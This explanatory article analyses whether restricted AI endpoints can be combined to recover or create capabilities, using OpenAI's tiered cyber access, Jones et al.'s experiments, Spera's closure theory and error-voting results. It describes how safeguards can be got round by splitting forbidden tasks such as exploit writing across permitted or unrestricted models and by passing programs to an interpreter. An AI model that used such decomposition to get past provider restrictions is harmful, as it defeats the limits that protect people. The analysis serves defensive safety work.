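# Combining separately restricted AI services to rebuild a broader capability

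## What a restricted endpoint is and what combining several would mean

An endpoint is an address where a program can call an AI model under fixed conditions of use. Companies that train large models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through endpoints. The trained model behind an endpoint, called the underlying model, can often do much more than the endpoint allows. A restriction is any limit on what an endpoint accepts, returns, retains or may act on. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant and a programmer's coding tool may run on the same underlying model, although the assistant will not write code and the coding tool cannot look up an order.

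A customer can have access to several restricted endpoints at once. Recombination means using them together, each within its limits, to do what none of them offers alone. Unlike a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules, recombination uses only calls that the provider permits. The caller, which may be software or a person, chooses which endpoint to call, stores the results and passes them on.

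Whether restricted services can be combined into a broader capability matters for comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model in which general intelligence belongs to a collection of task-focused services rather than to a single agent. According to a definition on the forum LessWrong, a service in this model delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. That definition does not specify what a large collection of services could do together.

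### How one model becomes several products

A trained model is a large file of numbers that a provider can run under many configurations. The simplest way to make a narrow product is to change the standing instructions that precede each user's message, the tools the model can use, and the filters that screen requests and answers. A provider can also train the model itself to refuse more under one setting than another, or train it further on specialized material and sell the result as a separate model.

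OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has done all of these within a few months. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that its new general model, GPT-6 Astra, had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. With suitable tools and access, such a model can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone directing each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later and kept its strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in Daybreak, the company's access programme for security work, came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the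 broadly released version reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a given flaw.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows how large the gap is. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the tier for approved defensive work. For cyber red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they count completed requests, so both refusals and failed attempts lower them.

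At the other end, OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk, denying them most of the dual-use cyber help (help that serves attackers and defenders equally) that ordinary customers can get. The same underlying model is therefore offered under at least three sets of rules. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had also trained a version of Astra specifically for authorised vulnerability research and opened it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive-style testing. It also reports that OpenAI extended early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. OpenAI conceded that the tiers also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own defences, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026).

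The restrictions that matter most in this example are on subject matter and on who may use the endpoint. To control who uses Daybreak, OpenAI checks identities, asks for legal attestations and requires individual account holders to use hardware security keys, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from customers' own programs only if they come from approved networks.

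Providers also restrict the type and length of an endpoint's input, the form of its output, and the tools the model may operate, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. For example, GPT-6 Cyber accepts text and images, up to 922,000 tokens (fragments of words), according to *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. It returns only text, and a provider could restrict output much further by limiting an endpoint to one word from a list. In Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

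Providers can also limit volume, whether the number of calls or the scale of a task. OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents outside its trusted-access programme and may review accounts that repeatedly try.

Removing memory between calls differs from the other restrictions because it can hinder the provider more than the customer. An endpoint without memory treats every call as the first. The calling program can get round this by storing earlier exchanges and including them in the next request, but the provider may be unable to link the calls. OpenAI acknowledges that when requests to Astra arrive in this stateless form, its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model still checks them, but cannot connect them into one sequence or pause the work automatically.

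### Recovering a capability and creating one

Suppose a customer with standard access to Astra assembled a proof-of-concept exploit from permitted calls. The customer would have recovered a capability that the underlying model already had, as the 92% under Daybreak Blue shows, but that the endpoint withheld. A combination creates a capability, by contrast, when it does something that no component could do even if its provider lifted every restriction. Something like this happens with harmless tasks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) cites earlier work in which models that handle different kinds of data, such as images and text, together solved tasks that none of them could solve alone.

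The distinction affects what a provider can know before release. Recovered capability is limited, at least roughly, to what the underlying model can do, so the provider can find the limit by running that model without restrictions. A capability created by the combination would not show up in even thorough tests of the components, because none of them has it.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because what a model can do depends on how long the tester lets it work. For example, OpenAI compared two older models in August: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was its general model, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training for security research. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A combination that makes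 a thousand calls should therefore be compared with the underlying model making a thousand calls. If it were compared with a single answer from that model, much of what looked like a new capability would just be the result of more attempts.

Refusals also make it harder to compare what the models can do. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced cyber requests, against 1.5% for Sol under standard access and 2.0% for Sol under Daybreak Blue. Most of that gap probably reflects permission rather than ability, because the test measures how often a model responds to such requests, and Sol, the general model, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI also reports better results for GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around Sol, but this raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly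 all of the limit on these requests came from refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model itself.

### Four arrangements

What a calling program can hope to gain depends on what stands behind the endpoints.

Several endpoints may share one underlying model, as the tiers of Astra do. Combining them will mostly recover capability the model already has and seldom create new capability, because every endpoint uses that same model. The provider is also in the best position to notice the combination, since it receives all the calls and runs them on one model.

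A provider may instead offer several models, though it still holds the records of every call. In late September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest model. It rates both as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and gives them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The restrictions therefore differ slightly between models. On a fixed set of prompts designed to get past cyber refusals, with the surrounding filters off, Astra refused 91.5%, Luna 87.5% and Sol 79.8%.

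When several providers restrict access, each draws its own boundary and ordinarily sees only the calls that reach its own servers. Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rebuilt its verification programme for cyber work around three tiers of access, as Riley reports. Anthropic may accept a task that Google refuses, and neither company has any reason to connect the part of the work it handles with the part the other handles.

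The last arrangement combines a restricted endpoint with a freely downloadable model. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine, where no provider logs its use, and can train away its refusals. Such models have generally been weaker than the best restricted ones. Jones and colleagues used this difference in their experiments, giving the difficult but benign part of a task to the strong, restricted model and the easy but objectionable part to the weak, unrestricted one.

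### The test for recombination

A good writer who asks an endpoint how to spell one word, and then writes an essay, has shown nothing about the endpoint. The point is obvious with a single word and easy to miss in an experiment with hundreds of calls, so it helps to have the process in exact form. Jones and colleagues give one. Let M be the set of available models, each of which returns an output o = m(x) for a prompt x. Let r(o) equal 1 if the output is what the caller wanted, and 0 otherwise. At turn n the caller looks at the transcript τ, which holds all earlier models, prompts and outputs, and picks the next prompt and model:

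a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The caller succeeds as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and fails after N unsuccessful rounds. Jones and colleagues had malicious outputs in mind, but the formula does not require the output to be malicious. It also applies to endpoints as well as models. Two endpoints that run the same underlying model under different restrictions count as two members of M, because they can return different outputs for the same prompt.

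Jones and colleagues point out that their formula doesn't limit the caller. A caller that can already produce the wanted output can give it to any model with an instruction to copy it, and r(o) equals 1. They therefore require the caller to be "bounded", and name two settings in which it naturally is. One is automation, where a person has to fix a single strategy in advance and cannot step in. The other is work beyond human ability, where the person could not have produced the result alone.

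A test of recombination therefore shows something about the endpoints only if the calling program cannot do the task without them. An experimenter has to run the calling program alone, then with each endpoint separately, then with all of them, and credit the combination only with what the last run adds over the others. These baselines can change the conclusion. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues asked for code that works but contains a deliberate security flaw. The downloadable model Mixtral 8x7B produced it in 25.3% of cases from a single prompt, and in 24.3% of cases when it edited code first written by a restricted model, Claude 3 Haiku. The restricted model had added nothing measurable, but a report of only the second rate would suggest that the combination works a quarter of the time.

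### A running example: the sourced report

A harmless example with three endpoints shows how recombination works. The first takes a search query and returns short extracts from web pages, each with the page's address. The second takes a text of limited length and returns a summary. The third takes a text and a question about it, and returns yes or no. None of them retains information from earlier calls. The user wants a sourced report on an open question, such as whether the return of beavers to a river reduces flooding downstream. The report should be several pages long, tie each claim to a source, weigh conflicting findings and reach a conclusion. None of the three endpoints produces such a report.

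If all three endpoints run on one large model that could have written the report unaided, combining them successfully would recover a capability that had been withheld. The combination would instead create a new capability if the search endpoint is an ordinary index and the other two run on small models that could not write a report under any conditions. An outside observer might not be able to tell these cases apart.

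The test rules out the most natural way of doing the job, in which the user reads the extracts and writes the report herself, because she could do that with library books instead of the AI services. The calling program must be a plain script that can store and split text, count, fill in a template and branch on a "yes" or "no", but cannot interpret what any sentence means. Its author must also finish it before anyone picks the question, since a script written for a question about beavers could carry the author's own knowledge of beavers into the report.

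## Why limits on each part need not limit the whole

The script that writes the sourced report fails unless the search, summary and yes/no endpoints are all available. The report therefore has a conjunctive dependency, meaning that it becomes available only when two or more other capabilities are present at once. Testing each endpoint separately can miss such a capability because no single endpoint provides it.

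### Closure, step by step

Take a finite set V of capabilities. A rule (S, T) has a set of inputs S and a set of outputs T, and means that anyone who has everything in S can also obtain everything in T. The rule fires only when all of S is present, so having most of S gives nothing. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that someone who starts with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, computes it in rounds:

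C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ, plus the outputs T of every rule (S, T) whose inputs S all lie in Cᵢ

The process stops when a round adds nothing new, which happens after at most as many rounds as there are capabilities in V. Using a capability does not consume it, so adding capabilities to the starting set never shrinks its closure.

Spera's worked example is booking a trip to Paris, with twelve capabilities and eight rules. The two capabilities in the starting set are understanding the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile.

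| Round | Inputs now present | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Profile, flight search, hotel search | Finding the best price |
| 3 | Best price and visa check; best price alone | Flight booking; hotel booking |
| 4 | Both bookings; flight booking alone; hotel booking alone | Itinerary; travel insurance; local recommendations |
| 5 | Both bookings and insurance | Discounted bundle |

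The two starting capabilities, the request and the profile, together lead to all twelve capabilities, but separately they achieve little. With only the request, the process stops after one round with four capabilities, because finding the best price also needs the profile. With only the profile, no rule applies.

The calculation assumes the rules are correct. Spera wrote the rules for the Paris trip himself and describes the example as a synthetic illustration. For real endpoints, experiments are needed to determine whether search, summaries and yes/no answers are enough for a good report. If the rules are wrong, the closure computed from them will be wrong too.

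### Two safe parts and a forbidden whole

Now mark some capabilities as forbidden, and call a set safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's central example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. There is one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. For instance, u₁ could be a tool that reads private files, u₂ a tool that sends e-mail, and f the ability to send private files to a stranger. The closures are:

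cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is not. Safe sets are therefore not closed under union: joining two of them can produce an unsafe one. Spera's counterexample is the smallest possible, because with only one capability besides f there would be nothing to join.

Two safe sets of capabilities, A and B, can combine into an unsafe one only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had just one, each capability in cl(A ∪ B), the closure of A and B joined, would trace back along a chain of rules to a single starting capability in A or B. The closure of the union would then equal the union of the two closures, so combining two safe sets would always produce a safe one. A provider could then rely on testing each endpoint separately.

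In the example, the tool u₁ passes its safety test because u₂ is absent, so the accurate result is "safe unless somebody adds u₂" rather than just "safe". A provider can't guarantee that u₂ will stay absent when customers can add another company's endpoint or a model running on their own machines.

Spera extends the result to groups of any size. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. Suppose several agents have capability sets A₁, …, Aₙ, each safe on its own. The group is unsafe if and only if the union of these sets contains a minimally unsafe set.

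If the union is unsafe, we can remove members one at a time for as long as the remainder stays unsafe. Because the union is finite, this process ends with a minimally unsafe set B. Conversely, if the union contains such a B, its closure contains everything in cl(B), including something forbidden, so the union is unsafe.

The criterion assumes that the agents pool all their capabilities, as a program that can call every endpoint effectively does. It is most useful for finding which capabilities to keep apart. Computing the closure of the union and checking it for a forbidden capability is quicker when the only question is whether a particular group is unsafe.

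### How often tools depend on one another

Spera also looked for conjunctive dependencies in 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks. Each trajectory records the tool calls for one task. He found at least one dependency in 383 of them (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

TaskBench comes with its own graph of which tools depend on which, and Spera treated that graph as correct. ToolBench has no dependency labels, so a program inferred them. It counted a capability as conjunctive if the trajectory contained a complete set of candidate inputs for it and no chain of single-input rules led to it from the tools in the trajectory. Two people also labelled 50 ToolBench trajectories by hand and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The kappa does not measure the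 program's accuracy, and Spera acknowledges that the program may have counted too many dependencies or too few. He planned to test it on two more benchmarks with independent labels, but lists those results as "pending".

Another reason for caution is that a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), attributes the same 42.6% to sessions of a telecom company's system with twelve capabilities. The two descriptions cannot both be right. The benchmark account's arithmetic is at least consistent. The hand-labelled samples were a tenth of each set, which implies sets of 500 and 400 trajectories, and applying the two rates to those sets gives 383 of 900, or 42.6%.

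Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how often a task needs several tools together, not how often combining them is unsafe. Most such tasks are harmless, like booking a trip. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer measure of unsafe combinations. It estimates that about one in five of the pairs of agent add-ons flagged by its scanner is a real risk.

In Spera's paper, a conventional workflow planner produced "AND-violations" in 38.2% of conjunctive cases, meaning that it went ahead with a step when only some of the step's inputs were present. These are planning errors and need not involve anything forbidden.

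### Which of Spera's other results hold

*Safety is Non-Compositional* is a preprint by a single author, Spera, at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers its methods. Spera writes that the phenomenon is "not a new mathematical observation" and points to earlier forms of it in logic programming and in computer security, where attackers have long combined minor privileges into major ones. The three-element proof and the group criterion are short enough to check, and both are correct, but several of the more ambitious theorems are not reliable.

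One of them is a claim of diminishing returns, meaning that each new capability should add less the more capabilities someone already has. Spera's own three-element example contradicts it. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability to the closure on their own, so under diminishing returns the pair could add at most two. Together they add three, because having both also yields f. The example is typical, since in a conjunctive dependency two capabilities together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

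Spera uses the theorem to show that a greedy strategy, which always takes whatever adds most at that moment, gets at least 63% of the best possible result. This guarantee fails without diminishing returns. Suppose a buyer can buy only two tools. Two of the available tools add one capability each, while two others add nothing separately but a hundred capabilities together. A greedy buyer picks the first pair and gains two capabilities instead of a hundred.

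The same example disproves a lemma about safe first steps, under which any capability an agent can safely add must be the single missing input of some rule. An agent with no capabilities can safely add u₁, even though the only rule is missing two inputs. Spera's proof that his "safe audit surface" covers every capability an agent can safely acquire relies on this lemma, so that proof fails as well.

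There is a fast way to decide whether a set B is minimally unsafe. The method computes cl(B) and checks that it contains something forbidden. Then, for each member of B, it computes the closure of B without that member and checks that the result contains nothing forbidden. Smaller subsets need no test, because their closures cannot be larger. This takes |B| + 1 closure computations, where |B| is the number of members of B, and Spera shows that each takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. But he also claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If that were also true, P would equal NP, which would settle the best-known open problem in computer science. The claim is almost certainly a mistake, although the follow-up paper repeats it.

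Listing all the minimally unsafe sets can be infeasible. Suppose a forbidden result needs five parts, and ten different services can supply each part. Any choice of one supplier per part is a minimally unsafe set, so 50 services give 10⁵, or 100,000, such sets. But checking whether a given customer's selection of services is unsafe takes only one closure computation. A provider that knows the rules is therefore better off testing the selections customers make than keeping a list of banned combinations.

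Spera's application of the theory to customer service shows how easily a calculation by hand can go wrong, even with only six rules. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) describes a telecom company's billing agent and payment agent as safe separately but able together to export customers' accounts in bulk, which is forbidden. Under the paper's own rules, however, each agent can reach the bulk export alone. Both agents start with the ability to understand a request and look up the customer. Understanding a request gives access to billing records, combining that with the customer lookup gives access to payment records, and having both kinds of records allows the bulk export. The example therefore illustrates a failure to test the parts properly, which an accurate closure computation for either agent would have revealed.

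### Properties that fail under connection, and properties designed to survive it

Computer-security researchers were studying this problem in the 1980s. McCullough's 1987 paper *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* is about a security property suited to connected systems. In this setting, high-level users, who handle secrets, share a computer with low-level users, who must not learn them. One natural requirement is noninterference, which means that nothing high-level users do affects what low-level users see.

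Two computers that satisfy noninterference can form a system that does not. McCullough conjectured that this happens only when there is feedback, where information can travel from one system to the other and back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved the conjecture in *The composability of non-interference* and also found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which confidentiality properties survive which kinds of connection. Most survive when two systems run side by side without communicating, or when one system's output feeds the other in one direction only. Feedback generally breaks them. One exception is separability, which requires that any permitted low-level behaviour can occur alongside any permitted high-level behaviour.

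McLean also explains why confidentiality is harder to preserve than an ordinary requirement. Suppose a system must always output the sum of two inputs. An observer can check that requirement on each run separately, and removing possible runs can't break it. But confidentiality depends on the whole set of possible runs, because a low-level user learns nothing only if the same observations could have occurred with different secrets.

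McLean's example starts with a system that allows every conceivable run. Low-level users learn nothing, because anything they see is compatible with any secret. If we keep only the runs in which each high-level input reappears one step later as low-level output, low-level users can read the secrets directly, even though every remaining run was possible in the secure system. Connecting two systems can remove runs in a similar way, because one system's output then determines the other's input.

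This matters for restricted endpoints because a calling program routinely creates feedback between them. It sends one endpoint's answer to a second and uses the reply to choose its next query to the first. A confidentiality property that is preserved only when systems are connected one way therefore offers little assurance, even though the endpoints never communicate directly.

Some properties are designed to hold when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. When systems that satisfy it are connected, the combined system satisfies it too.

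*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) compares a cryptographic protocol with an ideal service in which a trusted party carries out the same task. The protocol counts as secure if no outside program can tell the two apart, even one that chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and runs other protocols at the same time. Because the definition allows for whatever else is running, a protocol that meets it stays secure "in any context" (2013 revision).

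Such a strong guarantee is not always available. A commitment protocol lets one party fix a value without revealing it and prevents that party from changing it later. Canetti and Fischlin showed in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties cannot build such a protocol with universally composable security in the plain model, where they have no trusted setup such as a shared random string.

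Restricted AI endpoints face a more basic obstacle, because Canetti's method needs an exact description of the ideal service. Cryptographers can write one for a sealed envelope, but "summarises text" is far less exact. It doesn't specify whether a summary may draw a conclusion that the text only implies, so there is no exact ideal to compare the endpoint with.

### Which limits survive when services are joined

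Limits on effects are the most durable. For example, suppose a bank transfer requires an instruction signed with a secret key. If neither the endpoints nor the calling program has the key or can obtain it, no rule has the transfer as an output. The transfer is not in the starting set either, so it never appears in the closure, however many services someone combines.

A limit on effects holds for the whole only if the parts cannot produce the effect together, which is a stronger condition than each part being unable to produce it alone. In Spera's example, neither u₁ nor u₂ can produce f alone, yet together they produce it. The surest way to establish the stronger condition is to find a final step that none of the parts can carry out. The calling program, including any person behind it, counts as one of the parts. An endpoint that returns only text cannot move money, but a caller with access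 to a bank account can act on the text.

Limits on each service's task don't carry over to the combined system. In the running example, the search endpoint only searches and the summary endpoint only summarises, but a script that joins them may produce something far outside either description. Limits on the form of the output don't carry over either. An endpoint that answers only yes or no reveals very little per call, but twenty answers can single out one of 1,048,576 possibilities. Removing an endpoint's memory limits the combined system even less, because the calling program keeps its own records.

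Many agents can use only the tools on an approved list, but how much this limits them depends on which tools are on the list. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that an agent can still run unapproved programs if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives. The agent passes the program to the interpreter as data, so every request names an approved tool and complies with the list.

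Franco and Gershenson also prove that no general method can predict whether an agent will do this if its tools can run for unlimited time. Real systems have limited time and memory, so it is possible in principle to answer the related question of whether an agent will ever request a program from a fixed list of dangerous ones. In the worst case, answering it still takes an impractical amount of computation. The proofs concern methods that must work for every possible agent, so they don't rule out verifying a particular simple one. An agent limited to narrow tools, none of which can run arbitrary programs, is much more restricted than one whose tools include an interpreter.

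A resource limit on each call limits the total only if the number of calls is also limited. If an endpoint allows r units of work per call, N calls allow N × r. For example, an endpoint that returns at most 500 words per call can return up to 10,000 words over twenty calls. Even a limit on the number of calls only works if it covers every service the caller uses, because someone with accounts at three providers has three separate quotas.

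A cap on each call still restricts any step that must happen within one call. For example, if an endpoint accepts only one study at a time, extra calls help a user judge a set of conflicting studies only if the comparison can be divided into smaller steps.

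## Splitting a task into permitted calls and joining the results

When each call allows only a little work, a caller has to split the task into subtasks that separate calls can solve, which is called decomposition. The residue is the part that the caller cannot split into requests the available endpoints accept. The report on beavers and flooding contains both solvable subtasks and residue.

### The sourced report, step by step

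Suppose the search endpoint returns ten extracts per query, and the summary endpoint accepts up to 1,000 words and returns about 80. The script's author finished it before anyone chose the question, so it can only be a general procedure for questions of the form "does X reduce Y?", with a blank for the question.

| Step | What happens | Who does the work | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The author fixes the order of the steps and the wording of every request | Calling program | 0 |
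| Split | The script puts the question into five search templates and later treats each extract as a separate job | Calling program | 0 |
| Choose an endpoint | Each kind of request has a fixed destination | Calling program | 0 |
| Call | 5 searches, 40 questions about relevance, 24 summaries, 48 questions about findings | Endpoints | 117 |
| Store | The script files every extract, summary and answer under the page's address | Calling program | 0 |
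| Check | 24 questions about whether a summary matches its extract | Endpoint judges, calling program acts on the answer | 24 |
| Join | 4 summaries of summaries, 384 questions that match sentences to sources | Both | 388 |

The numbers are invented but realistic. Five searches return 50 extracts, and the script drops repeated addresses, leaving 40. It uses the yes/no endpoint to check whether each extract gives evidence on the question, and keeps the 24 that do. After summarising these, it checks separately whether each one suggests that the answer is yes and whether it suggests that the answer is no, because a study may suggest neither. Suppose twelve studies suggest yes, eight suggest no and four suggest neither.

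The twelve favourable summaries come to 960 words, which just fits into one call. The script gets one summary for each of the three groups and then a summary of those three. These four texts no longer show which study each claim came from. To find the sources, the script splits the texts at the full stops into perhaps 16 sentences and checks whether each of the 24 extracts supports each sentence. That takes 16 × 24 = 384 calls. The finished document runs to about 2,200 words and gives an address for each claim and the number of studies on each side.

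The script still does not weigh the conflicting findings; it only counts twelve studies against eight. Its author can improve on the count by adding questions that suit any topic, such as whether a study took measurements or compared its results with a case where nothing had changed. But if the eight dissenting studies all looked at large floods and the other twelve at small ones, the conflict might disappear. The script would not detect this, because its author did not know the topic would be floods and so included no question about their size.

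The summary endpoint might identify the pattern when it merges the three groups. If it does, its model is weighing evidence in a call labelled as summarising, and the provider's restriction is looser than intended. If it doesn't, the permitted calls leave the weighing of evidence undone.

### What memory and repetition add

The script saves extracts to a file, so the last sentence of the overview can draw on one that arrived hundreds of calls earlier. The script also repeats a small task many times. Each judgement covers only whether one extract supports one sentence, but 384 of them together produce a full set of citations.

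In principle, memory and repetition can add far more than this. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model with an external memory it can read and write can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and storage. Without that memory, a model that accepts inputs of limited length and always gives the same reply to the same prompt is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine cannot even check whether the brackets match in a text of arbitrary length.

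In his construction the model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, plays the part of the processor, and a table of named values outside it serves as the memory. A small program runs the same cycle over and over:

1. It fetches the next prompt from the memory and inserts any stored values that the prompt refers to.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It picks out assignments in the reply, such as x = "1", and stores them. One of them names the next prompt.
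4. It stops if the next prompt is the word "halt", and otherwise starts again.

Schuurmans then wrote prompts that make this cycle imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, and a universal one can imitate all the others. His machine, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two symbols, which gives 30 combinations, but one state behaves the same way for both symbols, so only 29 cases are distinct. He ran the model on all 29 with randomness switched off, and it replied correctly every time. Since every step is one of these 29 cases, the imitation is exact however long it runs.

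He limited the outer program to simple pattern matching so that it could not do the computing itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that relying on an outside parser still weakens the result, and that a language model can be universal without external memory.

Neither result implies that such a loop could write about beavers. Schuurmans's prompts stated the rule for each case and gave worked examples, so the model needed no knowledge of the world, and a lookup table with 29 rows would have worked equally well. A universal machine runs whatever program it is given, but nobody has a short program for weighing evidence about rivers. A caller could in theory put an entire language model on the tape and have the 29 prompts execute it symbol by symbol, but that caller would already have the capability, and using it this way would be extremely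 slow.

The construction was also fragile. Several other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable replies to "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them all as "if, then". Better models have presumably removed that difficulty, but universality would still prove little about combining restricted endpoints. An ordinary scripting language is universal without calling any endpoint, so a test that first runs the calling program alone would not count universality as a gain from combining them.

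### How much a narrow answer can carry

A provider may restrict an endpoint to a short list of labels. Each call then conveys at most log₂ k bits, where k is the number of labels. The reason is that N calls can produce at most kᴺ different sequences of answers, so they can single out one text from at most kᴺ candidates. To obtain one particular text out of T possible ones, a caller needs

N ≥ log₂ T / log₂ k

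A text of 1,000 tokens, each of which could be any of 50,000 words, carries about 15,600 bits (log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per token). A call that returns one of four labels conveys at most 2 bits, so the caller needs at least about 7,800 calls to get the whole text. With a yes/no endpoint, the minimum is about 15,600 calls.

Real prose is more predictable than this, so the minimum is lower. If the calling program had its own small language model that could narrow each next word to 16 candidates, each word would need only 4 bits, and 2,000 four-label calls could be enough. Part of the writing ability would then come from the calling program.

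The minimum holds only if every answer is useful, so it is optimistic in this respect. To extract a report this way, the script would have to ask questions like "does the best next word come from the first half of this list?" It would also have to send the text chosen so far with each question, or the answers may refer to different texts. More calls will not help if the underlying model could not have written the report.

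This limit hardly matters in the beaver example, because the summary endpoint supplies the sentences and the caller uses the yes/no answers only to choose among them. Choosing 24 extracts out of 40 takes only 40 answers. A narrow output therefore restricts a caller much less if the caller has another source of text.

### How errors build up, and what voting does about them

Splitting a task into more steps also adds more chances for it to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all s steps succeed with probability pˢ. If p is 99%, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

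The usual remedy is to repeat each call and take the majority answer. With three calls per step, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With a majority vote of three calls, each step is 99.97% reliable, and 100 steps all succeed about 97% of the time. Voting raises the number of calls from 100 to 300, but a script that makes the third call only when the first two disagree gets the same answers with about 202. Voting only works if a single call is right more than half the time. If an endpoint answers a yes/no question correctly in 40% of calls, a majority of three is right in only 35% of cases.

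The less a few mistakes affect a task's result, the less reliable each step needs to be. The beaver script asks 496 yes/no questions, so at 99% reliability about five answers are likely to be wrong. Most of these errors would add or drop a citation, and the tally of twelve to eight would barely change. But a long proof or a puzzle can fail because of one wrong step.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models were asked for the whole list of moves at once, and their success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

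Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The reply contained the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. The program discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong. It repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

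Suppose that the right answer, with probability p, competes against a single wrong one. The chance that it is the first to lead by k votes is pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), so the chance of completing s steps without error is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would complete the million moves 34% of the time, and a lead of four votes 99% of the time. Such long runs are affordable because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each call asked for several moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if the whole sequence matched, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the length of the sequence.

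The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that gave a wrong answer in roughly one of every thousand short replies. The system still completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

However, the prompt gave the model a method for solving the puzzle, which was to move the smallest disk on every second turn, always in the same direction, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves that disk where it is. A few lines of ordinary code can follow this rule, so a script could have done the same work without the model. Meyerson and colleagues chose this set-up to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They also made a first attempt at having the model devise the plan, using multiplication problems. The model proposed ways to split each task and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers in the test and reached 95% accuracy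 with six-digit numbers.

### When the same error comes back

These formulas assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that an endpoint always answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other one wrong. Its average reliability is still 99%, and a sequence of 100 such questions still succeeds 37% of the time, but voting no longer helps because repeating a question it gets wrong produces the same wrong answer.

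In Towers of Hanoi, errors were close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But move 10,241 of the full run took 18 votes to settle. In the sample replies for both competing wrong answers, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on one peg for the top one.

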